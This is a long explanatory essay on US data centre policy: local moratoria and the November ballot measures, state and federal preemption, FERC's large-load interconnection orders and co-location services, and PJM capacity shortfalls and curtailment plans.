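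The alert describes two other cases that raise different legal questions. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750 MW data centre after the county confirmed that it could build by right. The developer claims "vested rights", which allow a builder who has relied on a valid permit to finish under the old rules. In Imperial County, California, the county adopted its pause as an emergency measure, which requires a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare. The developer argues that local opposition is not such a threat. At a hearing on July 28, the court pressed the county to name the irreparable harm it was preventing.

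Permanent bans are weaker still. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), a lawyer's guide, predicts that a total ban would almost certainly fail as the illegal exclusion of a lawful business. Saline Township, Michigan, faced this argument in 2025 after it refused to rezone farmland for a data centre. The developer sued for exclusionary zoning, and within about a month the township settled and let the project proceed. Temporary pauses are more likely to survive a challenge if the local body had the power to adopt them, gave proper notice and followed the right procedure. But the guide found very little case law as late as November, and a quick settlement like Saline Township's mainly shows what a local government could afford to defend in court.

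### What voters decided in November

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results went against the industry. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) lists the states as California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin. Some sources, such as Merino's *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (2026), give eight states, but that figure dates from before the election. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* also gives ten states, but uses a tally of 45 measures that defines them differently or more broadly.

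The 40 results were not 40 bans. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, breaks them down for the election site Ballotpedia:

- Voters adopted five full bans and twelve partial ones, most of them in Ohio. They also approved three six-month moratoria, all in Maine.
- Five other binding measures set conditions. Grove City, Ohio, for example, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day.
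- Voters rejected six proposals that would have helped particular projects or sites. Four of these were rezonings in one Ohio city, Wilmington.
- Nine measures were non-binding statements of opinion.

That leaves 25 new binding limits. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio. Many of the limits apply only to data centres above about 25 MW, and state law often protects projects that already have approval, as National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* points out. The full bans may also face the same exclusion argument that defeated Saline Township.

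Ballot measures tend to appear where opponents have already organised, so their results exaggerate how strongly the average town would vote against a data centre. But polls also show opposition. In September, 72% of voters told Quinnipiac University that they would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where people voted 325 to 105 against requiring independent reviews and public hearings for large projects. The measure would not have affected the data centre that Applied Digital was already building there (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). A councilman warned that if it passed, the company might try to remove its site from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue. Clarksville, Arkansas, followed on December 1, when about 65% of roughly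 1,000 voters approved bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre (Arkansas Advocate, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The developer, not the city, must repay the bonds. Construction had already begun in both places, so neither vote shows that people would have accepted a project they could still stop.

Voters in Coweta County, Georgia, will decide on January 12 whether to reverse the rezoning for the $17 billion Project Sail data centre and ban all other data centres. County leaders narrowly approved the rezoning, and opponents then collected more than 11,000 signatures, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026).

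### Overriding local decisions

The main federal attempt to speed up data centre construction is Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025. It covers, among others, projects that add more than 100 MW of load or involve at least $500 million of committed investment. Trump told agencies to exempt more of these projects from full environmental review, to consider a general Army Corps permit for them, and to offer federal land. The order probably changes little for an ordinary project on private land, because the county, the state and the utility make the slow decisions. It matters more for projects that cross wetlands or need a pipeline over federal land.

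Federal sites could have a larger effect. The day after the order, the Department of Energy named four of its own sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department is also a partner in the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio, which SoftBank and its affiliate SB Energy are developing. OpenAI said in August that it had secured 8 GW there. Construction of the first phase was due to start in 2026 and the first capacity was due to open in 2028, at a total cost that may exceed $500 billion, according to UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes*. The campus is still mostly a plan, but if developers complete it, it will have a larger effect than a great many county moratoria.

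Some members of Congress instead want to override local governments by stopping construction. On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House on June 24. The halt would apply even in counties that want a data centre, just as a federal siting law would override counties that refuse one. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, has endorsed a national moratorium. Most Democrats in Congress had not done so by July, and neither chamber has passed the bill.

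States can override their towns more easily, and West Virginia has done so. Under House Bill 2014, which Governor Patrick Morrisey signed in April 2025, counties and cities cannot apply their zoning, noise or lighting rules to data centres that the state has certified, or to the small private grids that supply them. The host county receives 30% of the property tax from such a data centre, and the state allocates the rest. Opponents can still challenge the state's environmental permits, as residents of Tucker County did in 2025 when they appealed an air permit for a gas plant meant to power a data centre.

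Few states seem likely to copy West Virginia soon. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that preemption worked for housing but is unlikely to work for data centres because they are so unpopular. In Texas, a state senator has promised to challenge San Marcos's ban on data centres, the first by a city in the state (Hallas, 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*). Pennsylvania's new conditions, by contrast, give local approval more weight. Until August, the state gave data centres priority for its permits, Fortune (2026) reports.

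### Should the neighbours have the last word?

People next to a data centre live with its noise and exhaust, and may share a water supply with it. Officials who live elsewhere can easily undervalue these burdens. Developers also have a reason to choose places where residents are unlikely to oppose them effectively. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the current opposition to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from xAI's facility and the lack of public oversight. The groups wanted a say in whether such facilities are built in their communities, as well as protection from the pollution. A veto gives a community bargaining power that a right to comment at a hearing does not.

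Electing a council does not always give residents that say. In Harwood, the mayor had signed a non-disclosure agreement with Applied Digital, and residents had 21 days between the announcement and the start of construction, according to Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*. The mayor does not regret signing. He believes the neighbouring city of Fargo would otherwise have taken the project, leaving Harwood with no tax revenue. He may be right, but towns that fear losing a project to their neighbours have a reason to approve it quickly and quietly, which is a good argument against leaving the decision entirely to them.

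Communities can also refuse data centres that would do more good than harm. Suppose a data centre would do $20 million of harm to its neighbours and bring $100 million of benefits, spread thinly over the whole country. The neighbours will vote no, although everyone could be better off if the developer paid them $30 million. If most communities decide this way, the country will build too few data centres. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues similarly against a national pause, which he says would hand AI to China.

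Local vetoes have so far had very little effect on how much data-centre capacity the United States will build, if Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) is right. The consultancy expects the country to add 121 GW from 2027 to 2030. Only 16% of the planned capacity it expects to be built still needs approval. A new pause in Texas lasting until September 2027 would delay about 3 GW. If the pauses continued for another year, capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 GW instead of 177 GW. Slow construction delays far more. But these figures mostly concern projects whose developers found their sites before the backlash. A ban adopted in 2026 will mostly affect projects that nobody has proposed yet, so the effect could be much larger in the 2030s.

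Some projects will move if they are refused. After Kotek blocked a data centre on state prison land in Salem, its developers submitted plans for a private site, just before the city council met to consider a moratorium. In Ohio, twelve cities voted on charter bans. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) reports that an industry lobbyist, who has an obvious interest in raising the possibility, hoped the state would not drive developers elsewhere. When a project does move, the country loses less from the refusal, but the harm may fall on a community less able to fight it in court.

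The better objection to local control is that a town's borders rarely match the area affected. Noise mostly stays close to the site, but air pollution and water use can affect places well beyond the county, and a new data centre may raise electricity bills across a utility's whole territory. The 430 people who voted in Harwood had no reason to consider customers two counties away. A town can therefore accept a project too readily as well as refuse one too quickly. This is a reason for states to set rules on water, air and grid costs that no town can waive, while the local government still decides whether it wants the building.

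Such a division would work only while enough towns approve data centres. Payment can help persuade them, but small towns may bargain badly. Clarksville offered a 65% cut in property tax for 30 years, and Debra Hobbs, a former state representative who helped force the referendum, thinks it gave away far too much. The developer had also donated $150,000 to the school district, which she believes helped to win votes. Michigan legislators have proposed requiring developers to sign a binding agreement on local hiring, water and investment before they can get site approval or a utility connection. New York plans a weaker form of help, guidance for local negotiators. If towns still refused after fair offers, a state would have a much stronger case for overriding them than West Virginia had when it removed its towns' power at the outset.

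Pauses also benefit the owners of sites that already have permits and power, though supporters seldom mention this. Those sites become more valuable when new ones are hard to get, and their owners may be able to charge higher rents. A moratorium in effect exempts existing data centres, so residents who already live beside one get no relief.

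## Who gets connected to the American power grid, and in what order?

A developer whose site has local approval still needs electricity, and the United States has no national queue for getting it. Most data centres apply to the local utility, which owns the nearby lines and follows its own procedures. In many states, a regional grid operator plans and runs the high-voltage network for the utilities that own it. One such operator, PJM, has no queue for large customers, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026). Instead, PJM asks utilities each year how much new demand they expect, and 12 of them presented figures in September. Two data centres on either side of a utility boundary can therefore wait very different lengths of time to use the same regional grid.

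### From application to power

A request goes through roughly six steps, most of which FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes:

1. The developer applies to the utility and states the site, the peak demand and how fast demand will grow.
2. The developer pays a fee and a deposit towards the cost of the study. At the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, the fee is $10,000 and the deposit is $100,000, or $300,000 if the project needs the most detailed simulation.
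3. Engineers add the new demand to a computer model of the grid and look for lines that would overload or voltages that would leave their safe range. The detailed simulation covers the fractions of a second after a fault, when a whole data centre may switch itself off.
4. The utility tells the developer which upgrades the project needs, what they should cost and how long they should take.
5. The parties sign contracts that settle who pays, how much collateral the customer posts and how it must behave once connected.
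6. The utility builds the upgrades and energises the site. Many data centres start far below their full demand, so the utility spends the money well before most of the revenue arrives.

PJM runs a first-ready, first-served queue for power plants and some transmission customers. It puts applicants into groups, studies each group in three phases, and makes applicants decide after each phase whether to go on. Applicants pay the full cost of any upgrade needed only because of their projects. A data centre that buys its power from the utility in the ordinary way normally bypasses this queue. The utility plans the upgrades, PJM checks only that they do no harm elsewhere, and the customers in that utility's zone share the cost.

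### Why the queues fill up

Applying for a grid connection costs little compared with what the connection is worth. Suppose a developer wants to build a single one-gigawatt campus for at least $40 billion and cannot tell which of five possible sites will get power first. At SPP's highest rate, applying for all five would cost $1.55 million, or about 0.004% of the price of the campus. FERC accepted SPP's deposits partly because they would discourage speculative requests. The deposits may deter applicants who have no money or plan, but they are far too small to stop a serious company from applying for all five sites.

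A company that files requests for five sites and builds on only one may be acting in good faith. The Corporate Energy Buyers Association told FERC that developers file several requests to find out what each site would cost and when it would have power. Often they can get that information only by applying. Problems arise when the company withdraws the other four requests, perhaps after engineers have spent months on them.

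If three applicants each want 300 MW from a line with room for 600 MW, and the utility studies them one at a time, the first two fit and the third gets a $90 million bill for a new line. If the first applicant was never going to build, nobody needs the new line, but the third may give up because of the bill.

Studying all three applicants together is fairer because each then pays $30 million. But if one withdraws, the other two fit on the existing line, and engineers have to rerun the study to find that out. Batch studies therefore work best when doubtful applicants leave early.

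In 2026, FERC suggested that applicants pay a non-refundable fee at the start, then commit more money or reach further milestones at each phase of the study. Staging the commitments is sensible because developers cannot honestly promise to pay a cost they have not yet seen. FERC also suggested making applicants disclose substantially similar requests elsewhere. This should help with duplicate requests, at least if developers cannot avoid disclosure by setting up a separate company for each site. It would not address speculators who have only one site and hope to sell it.

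Phantom requests also distort forecasts. ComEd, the utility for the Chicago area, recently asked PJM to plan for 11 GW of additional large-customer demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had asked for a year earlier. If PJM accepts a forecast that turns out to be too high, other customers pay for power lines that are only half used, while rejecting an accurate forecast means the lines are built too late.

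### Where federal authority stops

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, in which the buyer resells the power. States regulate retail sales to final users and decide where power plants go. A gigawatt data centre involves both state and federal authority. Selling it power is a retail sale because it is a final user, but it connects directly to the interstate high-voltage grid, and the cost of the upgrades it needs goes into transmission rates that FERC regulates.

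Those costs can spread to other states. Buckeye, an Ohio power supplier owned by electric cooperatives, told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth in the zone of Dominion, a Virginia utility, led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Most of that growth came from data centres. PJM divides half the cost of large regional lines among all its zones according to their demand, and Ohio's regulators cannot refuse the state's share.

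The Kansas utility commission makes large customers pay a minimum amount towards transmission, which protects Kansans if a local project shrinks. The commission said Kansans have no such protection if SPP plans a regional network around data centres in several states and some of them never open.

FERC has had standard rules for connecting power plants since 2003, but it historically stayed out of how customers connect, according to *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, an alert from the law firm White & Case. In June 2026, FERC concluded that it alone has authority over how grid operators and utilities study transmission service for large customers, because those studies determine which grid upgrades are needed and the cost of the upgrades enters federal rates. States keep control over the retail contract, who may sell the power and where the data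 centre is located.

This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it only partly protects households. Although FERC can prevent one utility's customers from paying for another's upgrades, a state can still let a utility put a data centre's share of the cost on household bills. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, has said that "free riding" by data centres is not an option, but White & Case point out that the states hold the main tools for preventing it.

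### From one national rule to six orders

The Department of Energy had wanted FERC to go further. On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright proposed that FERC set national rules for connecting customers of 20 MW or more. Grid operators would standardise study deposits and evaluate new customers together with new power plants, and each customer would pay 100% of the cost of the grid upgrades it needed. Wright argued that FERC had jurisdiction over any large customer connecting directly to the interstate grid. Nearly 175 parties filed more than 3,500 pages of comments, and state regulators were among the opponents.

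FERC did not adopt the rule. On June 18, 2026, it issued separate "show cause" orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction: PJM, SPP, and the operators for the Midwest (MISO), California (CAISO), New York (NYISO) and New England (ISO-NE). FERC preliminarily found that each operator's tariff, its official rules and prices, appeared unjust and unreasonable. The orders gave each operator 60 days to defend its tariff or propose changes.

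FERC said it acted region by region because the operators have different markets and some had already begun reforms. National Law Review notes that the orders let FERC move faster than a formal rulemaking would, which was probably another reason. The law firm Balch & Bingham (2026) adds that a national rule risked intruding on the states' authority over retail service, siting and the adequacy of supply. A court could have struck down such a rule for the whole country, whereas a defect specific to one regional order should do less damage. All six orders, however, rest on the same theory of federal authority.

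This choice means developers now face six sets of rules, and smaller parties have to follow six proceedings at once. White & Case question whether comments on a national proposal give FERC enough evidence to rule against a particular operator's tariff. The orders also cover only two-thirds of the demand subject to FERC-regulated rates, according to Baker Donelson's *Speed to Power*. Much of the Southeast and Northwest has no regional operator, and FERC only encouraged utilities there to do the same. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would use more of its authority "if our hand is forced".

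FERC suggested applying the new rules to customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts. A campus would count as one customer even if it had several connections, so a developer could not avoid the rules by splitting a 200 MW site into five 40 MW hookups. The study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. Operators should also check whether newer equipment, such as sensors that show how much a line can safely carry in current weather, would be faster or cheaper than a new line.

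The orders also deal with customers who use less power than they requested. Suppose a utility spends $200 million on upgrades for a 1,000 MW campus that ends up drawing only 400 MW. If payments follow actual use, the campus covers about $80 million and other customers pay the rest. FERC wants an agreement with a minimum payment based on the megawatts requested, backed by collateral. But it would require this of whoever buys the transmission service, which is usually the utility that supplies the data centre. Whether the utility can recover the money from the data centre depends on their retail contract, and therefore on the state.

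### Buying only part of a connection

FERC had started with a narrower problem, PJM's lack of clear rules for co-location, which means putting a data centre beside a power plant. Some developers had planned such sites because they were tired of waiting for PJM. On December 18, 2025, FERC found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear co-location rules, and told PJM to create three new services alongside its ordinary one.

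| Service | What the customer may draw from the grid |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network service | Its full demand at all times, once any upgrades are finished |
| Interim non-firm | Whatever the grid can spare while the upgrades are under construction |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed number of megawatts at all times, and nothing above that |
| Non-firm contract demand | Up to a fixed number of megawatts when the grid has room |

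*FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (Morton, 2026) quotes FERC's example of a 1,000 MW data centre beside a 900 MW power plant. Under ordinary service, PJM would plan wires and generating capacity for all 1,000 MW in case the plant broke down. Under firm contract demand, the data centre buys 100 MW of firm service and takes the other 900 MW from the plant. PJM then plans for only 100 MW, and the data centre pays capacity charges on that amount.

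The saving is real only if the data centre keeps to its 100 MW limit. When the plant fails, the data centre must immediately cut its demand by 900 MW or switch to its own backup, because the grid is not set up to supply it with more than 100 MW. FERC therefore requires control equipment that enforces the limit. The data centre could add non-firm service, which would let it keep running when the grid had spare power.

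Even a data centre that draws nothing from the grid depends on it to keep the frequency steady and to restart the co-located power plant after a blackout. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* explains that all co-located customers must pay for both services. FERC also restricted an older practice called netting, in which a customer subtracts its own generation from its demand and pays transmission charges only on the difference. Netting made sense for a paper mill with a small boiler, but it would let a gigawatt campus avoid most of its transmission charges.

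FERC has changed the details twice. In April 2026 it approved rules that let a power plant serving a co-located customer ask for a grid connection smaller than its full output, so PJM studies only the power the plant may export, according to National Law Review's *FERC Provides Further Guidance on Co-Located Load Interconnection*. In June it upheld most of the December order. It exempted factories from the 50 MW limit on netting if their production stops whenever their own generator does, National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) reports. These factories would not suddenly need power from the grid when their generator stops.

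In its June show-cause orders, FERC applied the same idea more widely, asking why flexible customers with no power plant next door should not have the new services too. A data centre that pauses 900 MW of computing has much the same effect on the grid as one that switches that load to its own turbines.

### What the operators proposed in November

The operators could ask for 90 more days, which would move the deadline to mid-November, according to RMI, an energy research group. Most filed on November 16. All six proposals are now before FERC, which could still reject or change them.

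PJM's proposal is the most ambitious. Under its Fast Energization Process, PJM would study new power plants and customers of 50 MW or more together in a single 12-month cycle. It would replace three full impact studies with a screening period and one full study, and PJM expects the new process to be twice as fast as the current one, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

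Studying new power plants and new demand jointly makes engineering sense. A 500 MW data centre close to a new 500 MW power plant may need little from the wider grid, but separate studies would treat each as a burden and could require upgrades for both. The energy developer Eolian told FERC that PJM's study of one of its projects left out demand that everyone expected nearby and required expensive upgrades, so Eolian cancelled a plant that could have served that demand.

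The timetable is less impressive. PJM expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027, so the first results would come in late 2028 at the earliest. FERC had suggested that customers be able to apply at any time and get an answer within 90 days, so a customer that needs no new power plant could wait longer under PJM's plan. Miller (2026) argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the joint queue would slow down both customers and power plants. He works for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, whose members want quick connections, but he has a point, because a group study can only move as fast as its most difficult cases.

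PJM would also offer the new services to flexible customers that show they can cut their demand within five minutes of an instruction. A customer that failed once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). That is a strong penalty for a company that would have $40 billion of equipment sitting idle. In October, FERC had rejected a separate PJM plan to curtail large customers without matching new generation.

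SPP already has a non-firm service that lets customers connect for up to seven years while they arrange permanent supply. It now proposes to limit the region's funding of a new customer's upgrades to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million in total, whichever is lower. The limit is therefore $25 million for any customer of 50 MW or more. A 1,000 MW campus that needed $200 million of upgrades would have to pay the other $175 million itself, over a period of up to 40 years.

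New England would require every large customer that wants firm service to bring new power supply. California would keep its utilities in charge and add a temporary flexible connection. New York proposes firm, non-firm and zero-withdrawal services. It would also treat sites within two miles of each other as one customer if they are close together electrically, which would prevent developers from splitting a project between neighbouring sites to stay under the 50 MW threshold.

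### Texas, where one state makes the rules

FERC's orders do not apply to most of Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid largely separate from the rest of the country's, so FERC does not regulate wholesale power sales within it. The state can set rules for the interconnection study, the transmission rates and the retail contract without having to work out where federal authority begins. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, sets some of these rules and also covers cutting off large customers in emergencies.

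Texas utilities used to study large customers one at a time. That works for a few factories a year, but with hundreds of requests, each approval changes the assumptions behind the studies still in progress. ERCOT has proposed studying requests in batches, starting with a round it calls Batch Zero. Applicants would have to disclose any similar requests they have made elsewhere. FERC cited this rule when it suggested a similar one for PJM.

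The Texas queue reached 474 GW under a single authority, so the division between FERC and the states cannot explain its size. A better explanation is that applying is cheap and a connection is valuable, which is true everywhere. A single authority does make it easier for Texas to change the rules for its whole grid at once, or to halt every project at once, including those that were ready, as Governor Abbott did in August.

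### Who can afford to go first?

Grid operators increasingly offer faster connections to customers that can reduce their demand or supply their own power. Suppose a region has 1,000 MW to spare in all but 50 hours of the year. A customer willing to stop drawing power for those 50 hours can connect now and use capacity that would otherwise sit idle, while one that insists on firm service must wait for a new line or power plant. Other customers lose nothing by this, provided the operator can cut the flexible customer off when it needs to.

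The cost to the customer is modest. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt data centre costs about $7.9 billion a year before electricity, so each idle hour wastes roughly $900,000. Fifty idle hours would waste $45 million, or about 0.6% of that annual cost. Most developers would accept that loss to open a few years earlier.

SPP has proposed another non-firm service with much worse terms. It would apply in places where the grid needs no upgrades, and would cut a customer's grid power to zero whenever the local power price went above $25 per megawatt-hour. If that happened for half the year, the same data centre would waste about $4 billion. Few AI companies would sign up, although a business with cheaper equipment might.

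A fast track for companies that accept interruptions favours some over others. A company with data centres in several regions can move work elsewhere when one site has to stop, and a company training a model can pause more easily than one answering customers' questions. A hospital group with a single computing centre can do neither. But if the group needs firm power, the fast track leaves it no worse off unless engineers are taken away from the group's own connection study.

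Deposits are small relative to the cost of a large project. PJM's fast track for power plants takes up to ten projects a year and charges each a $500,000 study deposit plus $15,000 per megawatt, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). A 1,000 MW plant would therefore owe $15.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of its turbines. Similar deposits for data centres would hardly trouble a company that can afford the chips, but they would hurt small developers who prepare a site before looking for a tenant. Some of these developers are the speculators that the deposits should remove, but others find good sites that the large companies have missed.

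The fast track's other conditions do more to limit who can use it. A project must control its entire site when it applies and show that it can be operating within three years. The wait for new gas turbines is six years, so a gas developer can meet that deadline only if it reserved turbines long ago or buys someone else's place in line.

The same shortage weakens the case for customers that supply their own power. A new plant beside a data centre adds to total supply, but if a utility would otherwise have bought its turbines, the data centre is still competing with other grid customers, only for turbines instead of connections. Money and early orders count for more with turbine manufacturers than with utilities. New turbines for the 900 MW plant in FERC's example would cost around $2 billion, or roughly 5% of the price of the campus, and a large technology company can easily pay that.

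Using an existing plant is worse for other customers. If a data centre contracts for 900 MW that already serves the public, the developer gets its power sooner, but everyone else in the region has 900 MW less. PJM's definition of co-location covers both existing and planned plants. New England's proposal avoids this problem because it calls for new supply, though it favours whoever can get the equipment.

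Giving flexible customers faster service is therefore easier to defend than giving it to customers with their own power plants, and operators could offer it more widely. In its June orders, FERC discussed the new services only for customers of 50 MW or more. A university may be just as willing to shut down its 30 MW computing centre on a hot afternoon, but those orders would not entitle it to an earlier connection in return.

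## Who is cut off in a power shortage, and who pays for new supply?

Connecting a data centre to the grid does not ensure there are enough power plants to serve it. PJM did not buy enough capacity for the year that starts in June 2027, or for the year after. In July 2026 it proposed to make some new data centres the first to lose power in a shortage, and to buy the missing capacity in a special procurement. FERC rejected the first proposal and suspended the second.

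### How PJM's capacity auction sets a price

Each capacity auction covers one "delivery year", which runs from June to May. Plants earn the auction price on top of what they get for the electricity they sell. The auction has four steps:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand and adds a reserve, so that supply should fall short on no more than one day in ten years. For 2028/29 the region needed 156,013 MW.
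2. Owners offer capacity at a price per MW-day. PJM counts only the part of each plant that it can rely on in a shortage, so a solar farm counts for much less than a gas plant of the same size. Customers can also offer to reduce their demand.
3. PJM draws a demand curve, which sets the price it will pay for each total amount of capacity. The price falls as the amount rises.
4. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and stops where they meet the curve. Every accepted plant gets the price at that point, even if it asked for less.

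The last step can make a small shortage very expensive. An extra $10 per MW-day on the 138,318 MW that PJM bought for 2028/29 costs about $505 million a year, and nearly all of that money goes to existing plants.

PJM's capacity price rose ninefold in the auction for 2025/26. PJM then added a price cap and floor, and FERC extended both in April 2026 to limit price swings while PJM works on larger reforms, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). The figures below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve is spare capacity as a percentage of peak demand.

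| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Amount bought times price | Target reserve | Actual reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2bn | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7bn | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1bn | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4bn | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4bn | 20.0% | 14.7% |

### Why the last two auctions fell short

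PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) reported a shortfall of 6,623 MW, which PJM later revised to 6,517 MW to account for customers who use less when prices are high. The shortfall for 2028/29 is 6,831 MW. The American Public Power Association says the whole region had never fallen short before. PJM will have smaller reserves and a greater risk of blackouts, though blackouts are not certain.

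In the short run, the price cap explains little of the shortfall. Owners offered 1,277 MW more for 2028/29 than PJM bought, so accepting every offer would still have left a gap of more than 5,500 MW. Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that PJM's simulation without the cap gives a price of $554.72 and a total cost of $29.7 billion. Customers would have paid $13.3 billion more for at most 1,277 MW of extra capacity. High prices could eventually attract new plants, and PJM warns that the cap may reduce investment. But PJM held the auction only 23 months before the delivery year, and the wait for a gas turbine is much longer.

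PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) describes older causes of the shortfall. Owners closed about 54 GW of plants between 2011 and 2023, when demand was fairly flat. Since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that already had signed connection agreements. PJM argues that its queue is no longer the main obstacle to new plants. That may be true for projects entering the queue now, but developers of plants due by June 2027 probably applied between 2015 and 2021, when the queue was slow, so PJM deserves some of the blame.

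Most of the new demand comes from data centres. In its 2025 forecast, PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, 30 GW of it from data centres, according to The Vanguard USA. PJM expected large customers to add 9,033 MW of demand between the summers of 2026 and 2028. Serving that growth takes 8,492 MW in the discounted units PJM uses for capacity, which is more than the whole shortfall.

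PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, attributes $6.3 billion (38%) of the latest auction's cost to data centres, and $29.4 billion (46%) of the cost of the last four auctions together. Bowring has argued for a separate data-centre auction, and high estimates would support his case, but even he attributes more than half of the cost to other causes.

### The plan to cut off new data centres first

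When PJM runs short, it calls on customers who have agreed to use less electricity in exchange for payment. If that and other emergency measures fail, it tells utilities how many megawatts to disconnect. PJM's rules do not put data centres ahead of homes.

Under the July plan, new customers of 50 MW or more would have had to bring their own capacity. Those without enough by June 1, 2027 would have gone onto an interim service, and PJM would have cut their demand before using other emergency measures, according to Mondaq's *PJM Board Directs FERC Filing On Reliability Backstop Procurement*. They would have received compensation at a rate administered by utilities and the states. Customers can bring capacity without building a power plant. T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments* reports that Google is paying the company Voltus to assemble up to 100 MW from local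 homes and businesses.

FERC rejected the plan on October 9 because PJM would have chosen which retail customers lost power, a decision that is up to the states. FERC also found that the compensation "appears to establish a retail rate", according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

Its other objection was that the plan appeared to discriminate against large customers. Fifty new housing developments that need 1 MW each use as much capacity as a 50 MW data centre, but only the data centre would have had to bring its own supply. I find this objection weaker than the one about jurisdiction, because a data centre can plan for an interruption and often has backup generators, while a household usually can't plan for one and has no generator.

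PJM may still offer non-firm service to customers who choose it, but cannot impose similar terms on a retail customer that wants firm service. In March, FERC had also denied the market monitor's complaint seeking authority for PJM to refuse large customers it could not supply, RTO Insider reported. PJM therefore has to plan for customers that it cannot refuse or cut off first.

States can decide which customers lose power first. FERC commissioner David Rosner wants them to cut power to data centres without critical functions before ordinary customers, but only after PJM has used up voluntary reductions, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. No PJM state appears to have adopted such a ranking yet. In Maryland, the Office of People's Counsel, which represents household customers, complains that all four utilities left mandatory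 curtailment out of their first proposals for large customers. State regulators have scheduled hearings for December 8 to 11.

PJM has turned to federal emergency powers. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) describes an order of September 1 that let PJM call on backup generators as a last resort. The department issued a similar order in October, when unusually warm weather coincided with plant maintenance. Data centres own many such generators, so these orders can take data centres off the grid without anyone deciding which retail customers to cut off first, though people living nearby are exposed to the diesel exhaust.

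### What Texas did instead

Texas has already passed a law, Senate Bill 6, on reducing large customers' demand in a shortage. It covers customers of 75 MW or more, and the state's utility commission can lower that threshold. Customers that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their demand when ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, orders involuntary disconnections. The law exempts some critical industrial and natural gas facilities. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used up the reserves it buys in the market, it can also require large customers with enough backup generation to use that generation or reduce their demand. A separate voluntary programme pays large customers to reduce demand when given at least a day's notice.

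PJM's plan would have taken effect earlier in an emergency, and so probably more often. It would also have exempted customers that brought their own supply, which would have given customers a reason to add some. The Texas disconnection rule applies even to a data centre that has paid for a new power plant elsewhere on the grid. It ensures that large customers can be cut off, but does not clearly require utilities to cut them off before everyone else.

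Texas also has no capacity auction. Plants there earn their money mainly from selling electricity and reserve services, so a shortage raises those prices instead. Senate Bill 6 doesn't protect homes from higher prices, though it may spare them some blackouts.

### Buying the missing capacity

In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states agreed that PJM should hold a special auction by September and that data centres should pay the full cost, according to mestes's *Anatomy of a Delay*. PJM designed a one-time "backstop procurement" for new supply that can start by June 2032, with terms of up to 15 years. PJM would rank offers by how early they start and how little they cost, according to its *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026).

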